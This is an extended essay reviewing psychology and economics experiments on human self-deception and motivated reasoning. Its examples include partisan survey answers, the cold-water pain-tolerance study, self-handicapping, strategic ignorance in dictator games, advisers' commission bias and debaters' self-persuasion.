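An example shows why paying for "don't know" would matter. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which flatters the respondent's party, and a correct answer earns $1. A man who is 80% sure that the unflattering answer is right expects to earn 80 cents by giving it and 20 cents by giving the other. He will give the flattering answer only if supporting his party is worth more than 60 cents to him. A man who has no idea expects 50 cents either way, so he will give the flattering answer even if supporting his party is worth only a penny to him. But if "don't know" earns 60 cents, he will choose it unless supporting his party is worth more than 10 cents. The partisan gap that remains when respondents are paid only for correct answers may therefore come partly from people who have no belief on the matter.

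Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran a similar test on questions about the economy. They paid some people for correct answers and showed others an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. Both the payment and the appeal reduced the partisan gap, so people don't seem to need payment to set their loyalties aside.

### Insincere answers or better reasoning

Prior and colleagues conclude that partisans give answers that suit their party even when they "have, or could have inferred" less flattering information. Partisans who already have the information are saying something they don't believe, while those who could have inferred it may believe their answer until a reward prompts them to think.

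Partisans sometimes give insincere answers to surveys. Krupenkin and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Schaffner and Luks, who asked about photographs of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations. Republicans with a college degree were more likely than those without one to say that Trump's photograph had more people in it than Obama's. Education is unlikely to make people worse at comparing crowds, so many of the graduates who gave this answer probably knew it was false and gave it to support their side.

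Better reasoning is also a plausible explanation for why people change their answers when accuracy is rewarded, since Kunda's review found that people think harder when they want to be right. A Democrat may remember high prices in the early 1980s and sincerely say that inflation rose under Reagan. If a correct answer could win him a gift card, he may try to recall the later years too and change his mind.

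The payments for "don't know" are some evidence that partisan answers are insincere. Bullock and colleagues take them to show that people often recognise their own ignorance, and people can admit they were guessing without working out the right answer. But they may notice that they were guessing only when they stop to think about it. Payment could also lead people to give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct. Someone who thinks the official inflation figures are fraudulent might repeat them for a dollar without believing them.

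It would help to stop paying people for correct answers and ask them again later. If the payment had improved their reasoning, many should keep the corrected answer, whereas those who had been cheering for their party should return to their original one. Not every test suggests insincerity, however. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports on a study in which the partisan gap after the 2024 election appeared to reflect sincere differences.

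If the survey answers were insincere, there may be little distorted belief to explain. Olivier Armantier, John Conlon and Wilbert van der Klaauw, quoted in the newspaper Hudson Valley One, suggest that a reported expectation combines some noise with the true belief on which a person bases decisions. An election might change only the noise. Spending would then stay the same because the belief guiding it had not changed, and surveys would exaggerate how far desires distort belief.

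If payment made people reason better, the distortion was real but easy to correct. Partisans should then act on their distorted beliefs when mistakes have little effect on them personally, as in voting, and reason more carefully when their own money is at risk. The investors don't fit this prediction well, because they had far more at stake than a gift card and some still moved their savings in the direction expected from their party. Perhaps the higher stakes did not make them reason better, or perhaps their disagreement was honest and there was no wishful thinking to correct.

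An investor who believes in the new president's policies because he wants to, and buys shares as a result, would be an example of motivated cognition distorting a belief that then affects action. A partisan who gives a survey answer he knows is false is closer to a case of commandeering, because his party loyalty determines what he does even though he knows the truth. But he probably endorses that loyalty, loses nothing by answering falsely, and will often answer truthfully for a chance to win a gift card.

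## The cold-water experiment, in which people act to get good news and deny it

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, gave people a reason to change how long they put up with pain, which takes more effort than giving a flattering answer to a survey. Most of them seem to have done so without admitting it.

Thirty-eight undergraduates each held a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water for as long as they could tolerate it, once before exercising and once after. Before the second attempt, they heard a false claim that a change in tolerance after exercise reveals a person's heart health and life expectancy. Some heard that people with healthy hearts can stand the cold for longer after exercise, and others heard that such people can stand it for less time.

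On the second attempt, the students' tolerance shifted in whichever direction they had been told indicated a long life. Exercise, practice and numbness can't explain this, because all the students had exercised and had already been in the water once, and only the information they were given differed.

Mele (1997) reports in *Real self-deception* that most of the students denied having tried to change their times. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them believed they hadn't tried and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. On this account, they stayed unaware of the second belief because they wanted to accept the good diagnosis.

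### Why the sign is worthless to someone who admits faking it

Keeping an arm in cold water does not improve the heart. At most, how long a person can bear it indicates what type of heart he already has, much as a thermometer indicates whether he has a fever. Deliberately changing the time is like cooling the thermometer under a tap, which lowers the reading without treating the illness.

Suppose that half of all people have healthy hearts, and that 80% of these naturally last longer after exercise, compared with 20% of people with unhealthy hearts. A man who lasts longer without trying should think it 80% likely that his heart is healthy. If he would have lasted longer on purpose whatever his heart was like, his time is no evidence at all and the chance is still 50%. If he thinks there was an even chance that he would do it on purpose, he should end up in between:

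(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / [(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)] = 0.9 / 1.5 = 60%.

In this example, fully denying the effort makes the news 30 points better than admitting it. A man who wants reassurance therefore has to both change his time and avoid concluding that he did so deliberately.

People sometimes act to produce a good sign even when they have nothing to hide. In Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Under one theory, a student could imagine that if he voted, other people who thought like him would vote too. More students said they would vote after reading this theory, although a student's own vote had the same effect on the result under both. A student can admit that he decided to vote and still treat the decision as a sign of what similar people will do. In the cold-water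 experiment, by contrast, the sign loses its value once the person admits to producing it.

### How secure the result is

The students may have been lying to the experimenter. Admitting that they had tried would have meant admitting to cheating on a medical test, so even those who knew what they had done had a reason to deny it. Mele accepts for the sake of argument that most of the denials were sincere, but the denials alone don't show this.

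Some of the denials may also have been true. Most students probably expect to have healthy hearts, so a student who has just heard that healthy people find the cold easier to bear after exercise may feel less pain and hold out longer without trying. Roy Baumeister and Karen Pezza Leith, in a commentary published with Mele's article, point out that self-deception usually shows up only when researchers compare many people, because each person's conclusion is plausible on its own. Here, the difference between the groups shows that the information changed people's behaviour, but not which of the students who denied trying were wrong.

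In *Effort denial in self-deception*, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) found a similar pattern with different traits. In their first experiment, women changed their tolerance for pain in whichever direction supposedly predicted good skin in later life, while their ratings of their own effort shifted in the opposite direction. In the second, people searched for hidden pictures, and their performance was supposedly linked to self-control. They again did what would earn them a good result and denied the effort. The picture search makes it less likely that the whole effect comes from changes in how much the cold hurts. It doesn't rule out lying, since these people also had a reason to hide their effort from the experimenter.

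Fernbach and colleagues explain the denials without assuming that people hold contradictory beliefs. They propose that people divide their belief between two possible causes of an action, their own free choice and something outside their conscious control. Since people are unsure how much each contributed, they can favour the more flattering one. The man in the example above might move from 50% to 60% and then to 80% just by becoming less inclined to think he had acted on purpose.

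This kind of self-deception should be easier when the facts are vague. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) tested that idea in four experiments in which people tracked dots, and concluded that self-deception requires vagueness. The cold-water task is vague in this way because nobody can say exactly when pain becomes intolerable. Quattrone and Tversky suggested that a student could easily tell himself he couldn't have faked the result, because most people think that pain thresholds and the heart's responses are beyond voluntary control.

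The original experiment divided only 38 students between two versions of the story, so it gives a rough idea of how large the effect is. The later experiments changed both the task and the trait, so they support the general pattern rather than the exact result. There is reasonably good evidence that people adjust their behaviour to get a good sign, but weaker evidence that they don't realise it.

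### Choosing an excuse before a test

People also act to protect a belief when they handicap themselves. A student who fears failing an exam may go out drinking the night before so he can blame a bad mark on the hangover.

The psychologists Steven Berglas and Edward Jones demonstrated self-handicapping in 1978. They gave some students solvable problems and others unsolvable ones, then told them they had done very well. The students with unsolvable problems did not know how they had succeeded and had good reason to doubt that they could do it again. Before a second test, the students chose between a drug that would supposedly help their performance and one that would supposedly harm it. Men who had worked on unsolvable problems were more likely to choose the harmful drug than men who had worked on solvable ones, but the effect was not clear among women.

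Suppose that able students pass such a test 90% of the time normally and 50% of the time on the harmful drug, while less able students pass 20% and 10% of the time. A student thinks he is equally likely to belong to either group. If he fails without the drug, he should think it only 11% likely that he is able, compared with 36% if he fails with it. Taking the drug therefore makes failure weaker evidence that he lacks ability, but it also cuts his chance of passing from 55% to 30%.

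Unlike the cold-water trick, this one partly works even if the student is honest with himself. If the drug impairs performance, a failure after taking it is weaker evidence of low ability, whatever his reason for taking it. Hallam (2020), in *When Down Looks Like Up*, argues that self-handicapping biases a person's judgement only if he is also deceiving himself. That is plausible for the rest of the benefit, because a student who admitted that he took the drug to have an excuse would have to ask why he thought he needed one.

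### Whether people deceive themselves on purpose

In ordinary deception, one person knows the truth and intentionally gets another to believe something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes two paradoxes that arise if self-deception works the same way. The self-deceiver would have to believe something and its opposite at once, and he would have to trick himself while knowing what the trick was.

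Intentionalists accept at least part of the comparison with ordinary deception and hold that people deceive themselves on purpose. Donald Davidson, the best-known of them, tried to avoid the paradoxes by proposing that the mind is divided into regions, so that a person could hold contradictory beliefs without seeing the contradiction. He also argued that a self-deceiver must be aware that the evidence is against him, because otherwise he would have no reason to treat it unfairly.

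Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, contrast this kind of view with a "deflationary" one, on which self-deception is only judgement biased by a motive. Mele, a leading defender of the deflationary view, argues that people deceive themselves if a desire biases how they treat the evidence, this bias leads them to a false belief, and the evidence they have favours the opposite conclusion. They need never have believed the truth or intended to mislead themselves.

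Mele gives the example of Beth, a twelve-year-old girl whose father has died. She likes to look at photographs of the two of them playing and avoids remembering how often he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. Eventually she believes, wrongly, that he loved her more than anyone else. She chose to look at the photographs because they comforted her, not because she planned to change her beliefs.

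Mele gives a similar explanation of the cold-water experiment. To explain why a student held out for longer, we need only suppose that he wanted a healthy heart and believed that a longer time would be a sign of one. We don't need to suppose that he believed, even unconsciously, that he was trying to change his time. Mele compares the student to Ann, who enrols in law school because she thinks her parents would love her if she became a successful lawyer. Ann sincerely thinks that she just wants to practise law. Her wish for their love explains what she does, even though she doesn't believe, consciously or unconsciously, that it does.

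This seems right as a reply to Quattrone and Tversky, since their results don't require the extra belief. But Mele concedes a lot by accepting that the students tried to shift their tolerance, and that a desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it can produce purposeful action that the person doesn't recognise as purposeful. That goes beyond the biases he uses to explain Beth, such as paying more attention to pleasant evidence, which would work in much the same way whatever the subject. Extra attention to pleasant evidence would not produce the students' response, which depended on a fact about hearts that they had only just learned and would have been the reverse if they had heard the opposite.

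The men in Berglas and Jones's experiment clearly acted intentionally, because they chose a drug after hearing what it did, but they may not have known why they wanted it. Beth's case has the same structure, so the experiment doesn't refute Mele either.

### Why some wishes change beliefs and others don't

In another commentary on Mele's article, José Luis Bermúdez argues that a desire for something to be true can't be enough to explain self-deception, because people want many things to be true without coming to believe them. Someone may badly want to be rich and still have an accurate idea of his bank balance. An intentionalist can say that the self-deceiver also wants to *believe* the thing is true and sets out to make himself believe it. On Bermúdez's version, he may only intend to believe it whether or not it is true, which is less obviously self-defeating than intending to believe a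 falsehood.

Mele considers a similar argument from the philosopher William Talbott, using the example of Don, an academic whose paper a journal has rejected. Don wrongly convinces himself that the referees misunderstood it. Before he submitted the paper, he wanted just as much to believe that it was finished, and his evidence was no worse, but he kept working on it for another week. The intentionalist says that Don intended to deceive himself after the rejection but not before he submitted the paper.

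Mele replies that something must explain why Don formed this intention only once, and whatever explains that might also explain the bias directly. Before submitting, Don had a strong reason to avoid thinking the paper was ready when it wasn't. After the rejection, misjudging the referees mattered less to him. No intention is needed to explain why he was more careful the first time.

Neither experiment settles this. The students in the cold-water study all had much the same reason to want a good result, and the study didn't vary how much a mistaken diagnosis would harm them. Berglas and Jones did vary the circumstances, and the men with the most reason to doubt their ability were the most likely to choose a handicap. But both accounts predict that choice. Mele could say that doubt strengthened the bias by increasing the threat to the men's self-image, and Bermúdez could say that it gave them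 a reason to set about protecting a belief.

Both accounts also leave it unclear why someone who cares about the truth would act against that aim. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who also commented on Mele's article, attributes self-deception to the way people value delayed rewards. In experiments, people and animals often value a reward roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 + *kD*), where *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 per month, comforting news is worth 10 immediately, and an accurate diagnosis is worth 30 but its benefit comes four months later. On the day of the test, comfort is worth 10 and accuracy 30/5 = 6, so the person fudges the result. Ten months earlier, he would have valued them at about 0.9 and 2, and chosen accuracy. His preference would never reverse if value fell by a fixed percentage each month, as the standard economic model assumes.

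If Ainslie is right, self-deception involves a desire that the person as a whole would reject. The person wants to be realistic in general but makes an exception whenever a comforting belief is available. The cold-water experiment is consistent with this but does not directly support it, because nobody asked the students beforehand whether they preferred an accurate result or a reassuring one.

### Unconscious strategy

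The philosophers Funkhouser and Barrett argued in 2016 that experiments show a more deceptive process than Mele allows. They claim that some self-deception is unconscious but still strategic and flexible, and that it requires the person to retain some grasp of the truth. This challenges the common assumption that unconscious processes are rigid and simple. Huang and Bargh (2011), in *The selfish goal*, explain self-deception using a similar but broader claim that goals can operate without awareness.

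*Self-Deceptive Resistance to Self-Knowledge* (Hubbs, 2018) discusses a man who says that a woman might love him one day but whose conduct suggests that he knows she won't. According to Hubbs, Funkhouser and Barrett would say that the man believes the truth about her, which guides his behaviour, but has a false belief about what he believes. Applied to the cold-water experiment, this would mean that a student still knew, in whatever way guides action, that he was extending his time in the water.

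The cold-water results fit part of this description. The students' behaviour served a purpose and was flexible enough to change direction when they received new information. It is much less clear whether they retained the truth, since sincere denials are what we would expect if they had never noticed what they were doing, as Mele supposes.

Doody replied to Funkhouser and Barrett in 2017 that the evidence they cite doesn't establish robust unconscious self-deception, in which a person strategically pursues the goal of misleading himself. That goal is hard to demonstrate in the cold-water experiment. A student who extends his time in the water may only want a good result, and his mistaken belief about his heart could be a side effect. To show that he aimed to mislead himself, we would need to see him do something that makes sense only if he was trying to control his own beliefs.

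Experimenters could test whether students still knew they had prolonged their times by offering each one money to predict accurately how long he would last on a third attempt, with nothing about his health at stake. A student who really believed his heart explained his long time should predict another long one, while a student who knew at some level that he had been holding out should predict a return to normal. But the payment might prompt him to work out the truth for the first time, as may have happened when political scientists paid partisans for correct answers.

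Self-handicapping supports Funkhouser and Barrett somewhat better, and Hallam thinks it favours intentionalism in general. To choose a suitable obstacle, a student must see that the test threatens his opinion of himself and that the obstacle would excuse a failure. But he needs only to suspect that he might fail, not to believe already that he lacks ability. Mele makes the same distinction about a husband who trusts his wife but occasionally suspects her.

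### How much of a person's planning the desire uses

Unlike the people who read the gun-control table, the students in these two experiments acted to support a conclusion, and they used what they had learned about hearts or drugs to decide what to do. This meets part of the standard for commandeering. The self-handicapping experiment also involved a conflict of aims, since the men presumably wanted to do well on the second test but chose a drug that would make this less likely.

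However, a student in the cold-water experiment could only take his arm out earlier or later, and the men in the drug experiment could only choose between two drugs. The experimenters didn't block the easy option to see whether people would find another. The informed gambler has to plan over weeks to hide his losses, and change his story when his wife asks a new question. If the students really were unaware of their effort, they could hardly have planned on that scale, because they would have had to keep track of something they didn't know they were doing.

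Participants were right about the means, such as which result would look good, but may have been wrong about their own reasons. Purposeful action therefore serves the distortion here. This can do serious damage outside the laboratory. For example, a student who gets drunk before every important exam may have to leave university still believing in his own ability.

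## Money games in which people avoid learning whom they hurt

The students in the cold-water experiment changed their behaviour to get a flattering answer, but it is often easier not to ask the question. A shopper who suspects that a cheap shirt was made in a sweatshop can buy it without reading the label and go on thinking that he would never knowingly exploit anyone. This is strategic ignorance, which means avoiding free, relevant information so as to act selfishly without knowing the harm.

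### One dollar more or four dollars less

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied strategic ignorance with a dictator game, in which one player decides what both players receive and the other has no say. The game had two versions:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the other player | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the other player |
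| Option B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the other player | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the other player |

Some choosers knew they were playing version 1, and 74% of them picked B, giving up a dollar so that a stranger would get four more. Others knew their own payoffs but not which of two equally likely versions they were playing. They could click a button to see the other player's payoffs for free. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% did not click. Of the people in this second group who were playing version 1, only 37% picked B, and everyone who had not looked took the option that paid them $6.

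If the choosers had cared about what the other player received, more of them should have clicked. Let *w* be the value a chooser places on a dollar for the other player, compared with a dollar for himself. In version 1 he prefers B if 5 + 5*w* > 6 + *w*, or *w* > ¼. If he doesn't know the version, the other player gets $3 on average whatever he does, so he picks A, which is worth 6 + 3*w* to him. If he looks, he can pick B in version 1 and A in version 2, which is worth 5.5 + 5*w* on average. Looking is therefore better by 2*w* − ½, which is positive whenever *w* > ¼. Everyone generous enough to pick B in the open game should want to look, so about 74% should have clicked, and generosity should not have fallen.

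Dana and colleagues conclude that many people who chose fairly in the open game did so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

People might also leave the button unclicked because clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, or because they tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than a harmful act. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested these explanations by replacing the button with two paper folders that took equal effort and time to open, only one of which revealed the other player's payoffs. They also arranged the payments so that the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Generous choices fell from 78% when the payoffs were visible to 22% when choosers could avoid seeing them. Only 27 of the 54 students were choosers, so these percentages are rough, but they agree with the original result. They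 also suggest that people want the excuse of not knowing even when the experimenter can't judge them.

### Excuses, inattention and plain selfishness

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Its main result is that 40% of people avoid easily obtained information about how their actions affect others, and that this makes altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less common (quoted in Earth Notes' *General Bibliography*).

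Not everyone who avoids the information is looking for an excuse. Some would take the extra money whatever they learned, so they have no use for the information, and their absence makes the group that does choose to learn more generous on average. Others may not be paying attention.

The pooled figures suggest that 15.6 of every 40 people who avoid the information, or about 39%, would have been generous had they known. This rough estimate assumes that people who look behave as they would have if told the facts, and that people who don't look all choose selfishly. The other 61% would have been selfish anyway, though some of them may have been glad not to know. The 39% includes people who were merely inattentive, so the share who needed ignorance as an excuse to act selfishly is probably smaller.

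Spiekermann, drawing on his work with Arne Weiss, describes another possibility, that some people may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are sure it will help. That would explain why people pick A once they are uncertain, but not why they stay uncertain when they could find out with one click. Spiekermann himself holds that people have a duty to learn such facts when doing so is easy.

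A chooser who doesn't look need not believe anything false, since he correctly thinks there is an even chance that he is hurting the other player. He has avoided information without misreading any evidence, unlike people who make biased judgements of medical tests and political statistics.

Other money games do show distorted beliefs. In an experiment by James Konow (2000), which Spiekermann describes, people worked in pairs, each filling ten envelopes at an arbitrary rate of pay, and the one with the higher rate divided the joint earnings. The dividers kept 59% on average. When they later divided money between two strangers in the same position, they still gave more to the one with the higher rate, although they gained nothing by it. People who had not first divided money for themselves split the strangers' money equally. Some of the dividers had apparently persuaded themselves that a person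 with a higher arbitrary rate deserved a larger share.

### Batson's coin

In experiments published in 1997 and 1999, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked each participant to assign two tasks, one to himself and one to another person. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull. To see whether participants would follow a fair procedure, the researchers gave them a coin they could flip if they wanted to.

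In the first of these experiments, about half the participants flipped the coin, and around nine in ten of those who did gave themselves the pleasant task. If half of them lost the toss, as expected with a fair coin, about four in five of the losers must have taken the pleasant task anyway, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

A person who hadn't decided beforehand what heads meant could interpret the result in his own favour. But people still favoured themselves when the experimenters labelled the two sides of the coin. The bias disappeared when they sat facing a mirror, which makes people more aware of how their conduct compares with their standards. Those who flipped the coin and took the pleasant task rated their decision as more moral than did those who took it without flipping.

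These people probably wanted to think of themselves as fair without giving anything up to be fair. But some may have meant to obey the coin when they picked it up, and changed their minds when they lost.

### Seeing the commission before the evidence

Financial advisers have a similar problem when they earn a commission on one of the products they might recommend. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) varied when advisers learned which of two investments would pay them, in experiments with more than 2,000 participants, according to RIA Intel. Advisers gave more biased advice if they learned about the commission before evaluating the investments rather than afterwards. Learning about it first also changed their beliefs about the investments. A minimal justification kept the advice biased, but the bias disappeared when advisers had no justification at all.

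These advisers seem to have wanted the commission only if they could tell themselves that their advice was reasonable, since an adviser who cared only about the commission would recommend the same product in every case.

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, let advisers choose the order themselves. Product A had a 60% chance of paying the client $2. Product B had an 80% chance of paying $2 if its quality was high and a 40% chance if it was low, and high and low quality were equally likely. The adviser saw one ball drawn from B, worth either $2 or nothing, and earned 15 cents for recommending the product that carried the commission.

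A worthless ball raises the chance that B is of low quality from 50% to 75%. The probability that B pays is then 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%, which makes A the better product. An adviser whose commission is on B must then choose between 15 cents for herself and an average of 20 cents for the client.

When the experimenters set the order in which advisers saw the ball and the commission, that order affected recommendations if the two pointed to different products. In those cases, 79% of advisers who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the ball first. The order made almost no difference when the two pointed to the same product.

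### Planning what to believe later

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia explain this with a model in which people pay more attention to what they see first. Let *m* be the guilt, measured in cents, that an adviser would feel if she were certain she was giving the client the worse product, and let *r* be the probability she assigns to the product with the commission being worse. She recommends that product if *m* × *r* is at most 15. Suppose *m* is 25. If she has taken in the bad news about the product, *r* is 1, so *m* × *r* is 25 and she doesn't recommend it. If she barely noticed the news and still thinks the chance is 50%, *m* × *r* is 12.5 and she recommends it.

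In the model, the adviser's conscience may be stronger or weaker by the time she gives her advice. If she wants the money now but expects to feel scruples later, she should see the commission first, so that the evidence influences her less. If she wants to be honest now but expects to feel tempted later, she should see the evidence first. In both cases, she chooses the order to influence her own later beliefs.

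When advisers could choose for free whether to see the commission or the evidence first, 55% of ordinary online participants and 45% of people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law chose the commission. When seeing the commission first cost 5 cents, 41% still chose it, and when seeing the evidence first cost 5 cents, 30% still chose that.

The advisers who paid to see the commission first are more puzzling, because every adviser saw it before giving her advice. A purely selfish adviser could collect her 15 cents in either order, so she should never pay to choose one. Paying makes sense if she expects the order to change what she will recommend or how she will feel about it. She might also just be curious. When the commission was only 1 cent, 13% of advisers still gave up 5 cents to see it first, which left them worse off whatever they recommended. When the commission was 15 cents,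 41% paid to see it first. Curiosity or carelessness may explain some of that 41%, but not the increase from 13%.

Some advisers gave reasons that fit the model. One wanted to know the commission first to be "less tempted by the randomized drawing of product B", the evidence that might have favoured the client. Among those who chose to see the evidence first, 41% of the ordinary participants and 53% of the professionals said they wanted to limit their bias. They were also more likely, in a later task, to choose to learn their commission only after giving their advice (55%, compared with about 31% of the others).

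People's insight into these effects seems limited. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also asked outsiders to choose whether an adviser would see her commission first. Of the outsiders who were paid if the adviser followed her commission, 58% had her see it first, compared with 44% of those who were paid if she served the client. If everyone had understood the effect and wanted the money, the figures would have been 100% and 0%.

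Advisers chose whether to see their commission or the evidence first, and the experimenters overruled a quarter of these choices at random so they could compare advisers who wanted the same order but did not all get it. Among advisers who asked to see the commission first, those who got their choice were 9.8 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who were overruled. Among advisers who asked to see the evidence first, getting their choice made them 9 percentage points less likely to recommend that product. The two groups gave similar advice when overruled.

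The biasing order still worked when advisers chose it openly, which bears on the old paradox about whether people can deceive themselves on purpose. It is less clear that the order worked by changing what advisers believed about the product. The estimates imply that, after a worthless ball, a typical adviser who chose and got the commission first was about 57% sure that B was of low quality, compared with 59% for one who chose and got the evidence first. The correct figure is 75%. A two-point difference in belief seems too small to explain a gap of almost 20 points in their advice, although some people's beliefs may have changed by more than the average. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also asked about beliefs after the advisers had given their advice, so some may have answered to justify it. They did not ask what the advisers thought was ethical.

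### Plans that are one step long

The advisers who paid to see the commission first anticipated how their own minds would respond, and they got the result they wanted. This comes closer to motivated cognition commandeering strategic action than anything in the cold-water experiment, but their plan consisted of one choice between two screens.

The advisers also did not look for other means when that plan failed. Those who asked to see the commission first but didn't get to could still have taken the 15 cents, but they became less likely to do so. In Gneezy and colleagues' experiment, too, advisers stopped giving biased advice once they had no justification for it. If a desire had controlled their planning, they should have found another excuse or given biased advice without one.

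Some people in these games conceal how much they are keeping. In a study by Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner (2012), which Spiekermann also describes, readers of a German newspaper divided either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger. Among those dividing €3,000, 7.6% gave exactly €500 when the stranger would not learn the total, compared with 2.6% when the stranger would. A gift of €500 looks like an even split of €1,000. The people who used this trick understood what the stranger would think, but they were few, and the trick required nothing beyond choosing the amount.

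The desire for money also may not conflict with what these people want overall. An adviser who pays to weaken her future scruples may be content to be selfish and see the scruples as the nuisance. The advisers who most clearly disowned the desire were those who asked to see the evidence first, and they used their foresight to guard against it. When the experimenters showed them the commission first anyway, the desire did affect their advice, but without any planning on their part.

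## Debaters who come to believe their assigned side

Competitive debaters tend to end up believing some of what they were assigned to argue, even though they don't face the financial advisers' conflict between wanting a commission and wanting to think their advice was honest. A draw decides which side debaters argue, everyone in the room knows this, and they openly try to win.

### What the debaters believed before and after

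Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Two took place in person in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019, and two took place online during the pandemic. Teams were told the motion and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare with no research allowed, and then debated for about an hour. Debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, just before each debate, and straight after it, before the judges announced the result.

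One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the chance that a related claim was true. For this motion, the claim was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the chance that proposition teams would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Because this estimate excluded their own debate, they were rating the case and not their own skill. Finally, they divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, choosing among nine possible splits.

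At the start of the tournament the two sides had the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation they were about 7 percentage points apart, each leaning towards the answer that would help its case.

| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in helpful facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the assigned side's case (online competitions) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
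| Donations | 0.1 of a step | 0.2 of a step |

The donation gap before the debate was too small to distinguish from chance, so there is better evidence that debaters changed their beliefs than that they changed their attitudes. None of the gaps changed enough between the two columns to show that debating had narrowed or widened them.

Debaters did take in what their opponents said. At the online competitions, they could list an average of 2.8 opposing arguments before the debate and 3.5 after it. The debates also seem to have reduced political disagreement. Debaters were 4.6 points more likely to believe a fact that suited their politics before the debate, but only 1.4 points more likely afterwards. Many of them had just spent an hour arguing against their politics, while none had argued against their assigned side.

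On the second day of the online competitions, debaters again answered the factual questions they had been asked at the start of the tournament. The gap between the two sides' answers was still about 80% as large as right after the debates, even though the debaters had argued at least one unrelated motion in between. Repeating a question should, if anything, make people stick to their first answer. Schwardmann and colleagues could not contact the debaters after the tournament, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week.

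These shifts are modest, about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. They varied widely by motion. For a motion supporting the use of private military companies against terrorism, the shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average, while for some other motions there was no shift.

### Whether the debaters meant it

Debaters might have slanted their answers out of loyalty to their team, as some partisans do in surveys. Schwardmann and colleagues paid debaters for accuracy and, at the online competitions, randomly varied the prize between €5 and €50. The larger prize had no clear effect on either kind of belief.

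The payment rule penalised small misreports too lightly for this to be strong evidence. A debater's probability of winning the prize was 1 minus the square of his error, where the error is the distance between his estimate and the truth (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it wasn't). Suppose he thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true but reports 54% to support his side. His chance of winning falls on average by 0.04², or 0.16 percentage points. With a €50 prize, that costs him 8 cents on average, and only if the organisers pick that answer for payment. The difference between the two prizes would hardly have mattered to an insincere debater.

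Answers given the next day are better evidence of sincerity, because the debate was over by then and loyalty to a randomly assigned side should have faded. After hearing the other side's arguments, debaters also conceded that it had more of them, which someone determined not to admit defeat would be reluctant to do.

More experienced debaters shifted less on the facts, by about 4 points compared with 10 for the less experienced, but there was no such difference in how much they overrated their side's case. Debaters succumb to this bias even though their own community knows about it. Judges at the online competitions, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted it fairly well. They expected a gap of 10.5 points on the facts, when it was actually 7.8, and were almost exactly right about confidence.

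Preparation probably explains part of the shift towards the assigned side. In their 15 minutes of preparation, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and they seem not to have allowed for the fact that they had searched mostly for arguments on their own side. Someone who judges a motion by the arguments that come to mind will favour the side he has been working on. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the imbalance in arguments accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence.

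Under this mechanism, the debater looks for arguments because he wants to win, and the search changes his mind whether or not he wants his side to be right. A person with no stake, asked to list reasons for one side, might also come to favor it. The rest of the shift could come from wishful thinking, differences in the quality of the arguments, or something else, and we can't tell which from the study.

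### Convincing oneself in order to convince others

von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, offer a reason why people might be built this way. A liar has to keep track of the truth as well as the lie, which is hard work, and he may give himself away through signs of nervousness or strain. Someone who believes what he says has neither problem, and if he turns out to be wrong, others may punish him less than they would a liar. On this theory, self-deception evolved because it made people better at deceiving others. It also explains why people overrate themselves, since confidence impresses others even when it is unwarranted.

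Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested the theory in two steps. In the first experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Afterwards, half were told they could earn €15 by persuading other participants, playing employers, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Everyone then privately estimated their own chance of being in the top two, with a payment for accuracy. The average estimate was 62.0% among those told about the €15 and 57.8% among the others.

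Leaving out one unusually pessimistic person in the second group made that result statistically insignificant. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% compared with 54.4%.

The experimenters next tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Confident people may persuade better because they are more able or more charming, so the experimenters needed to change people's confidence at random. Each contestant saw one ball drawn from an urn of 20. If he was in the top two, 15 of the balls were black, and if he wasn't, only 5 were. Someone who had been 60% sure he was in the top two should have become 82% sure after seeing a black ball and 33% sure after seeing a red one. The ball was misleading one time in four, so people who had done equally well on the test ended up with very different opinions of themselves.

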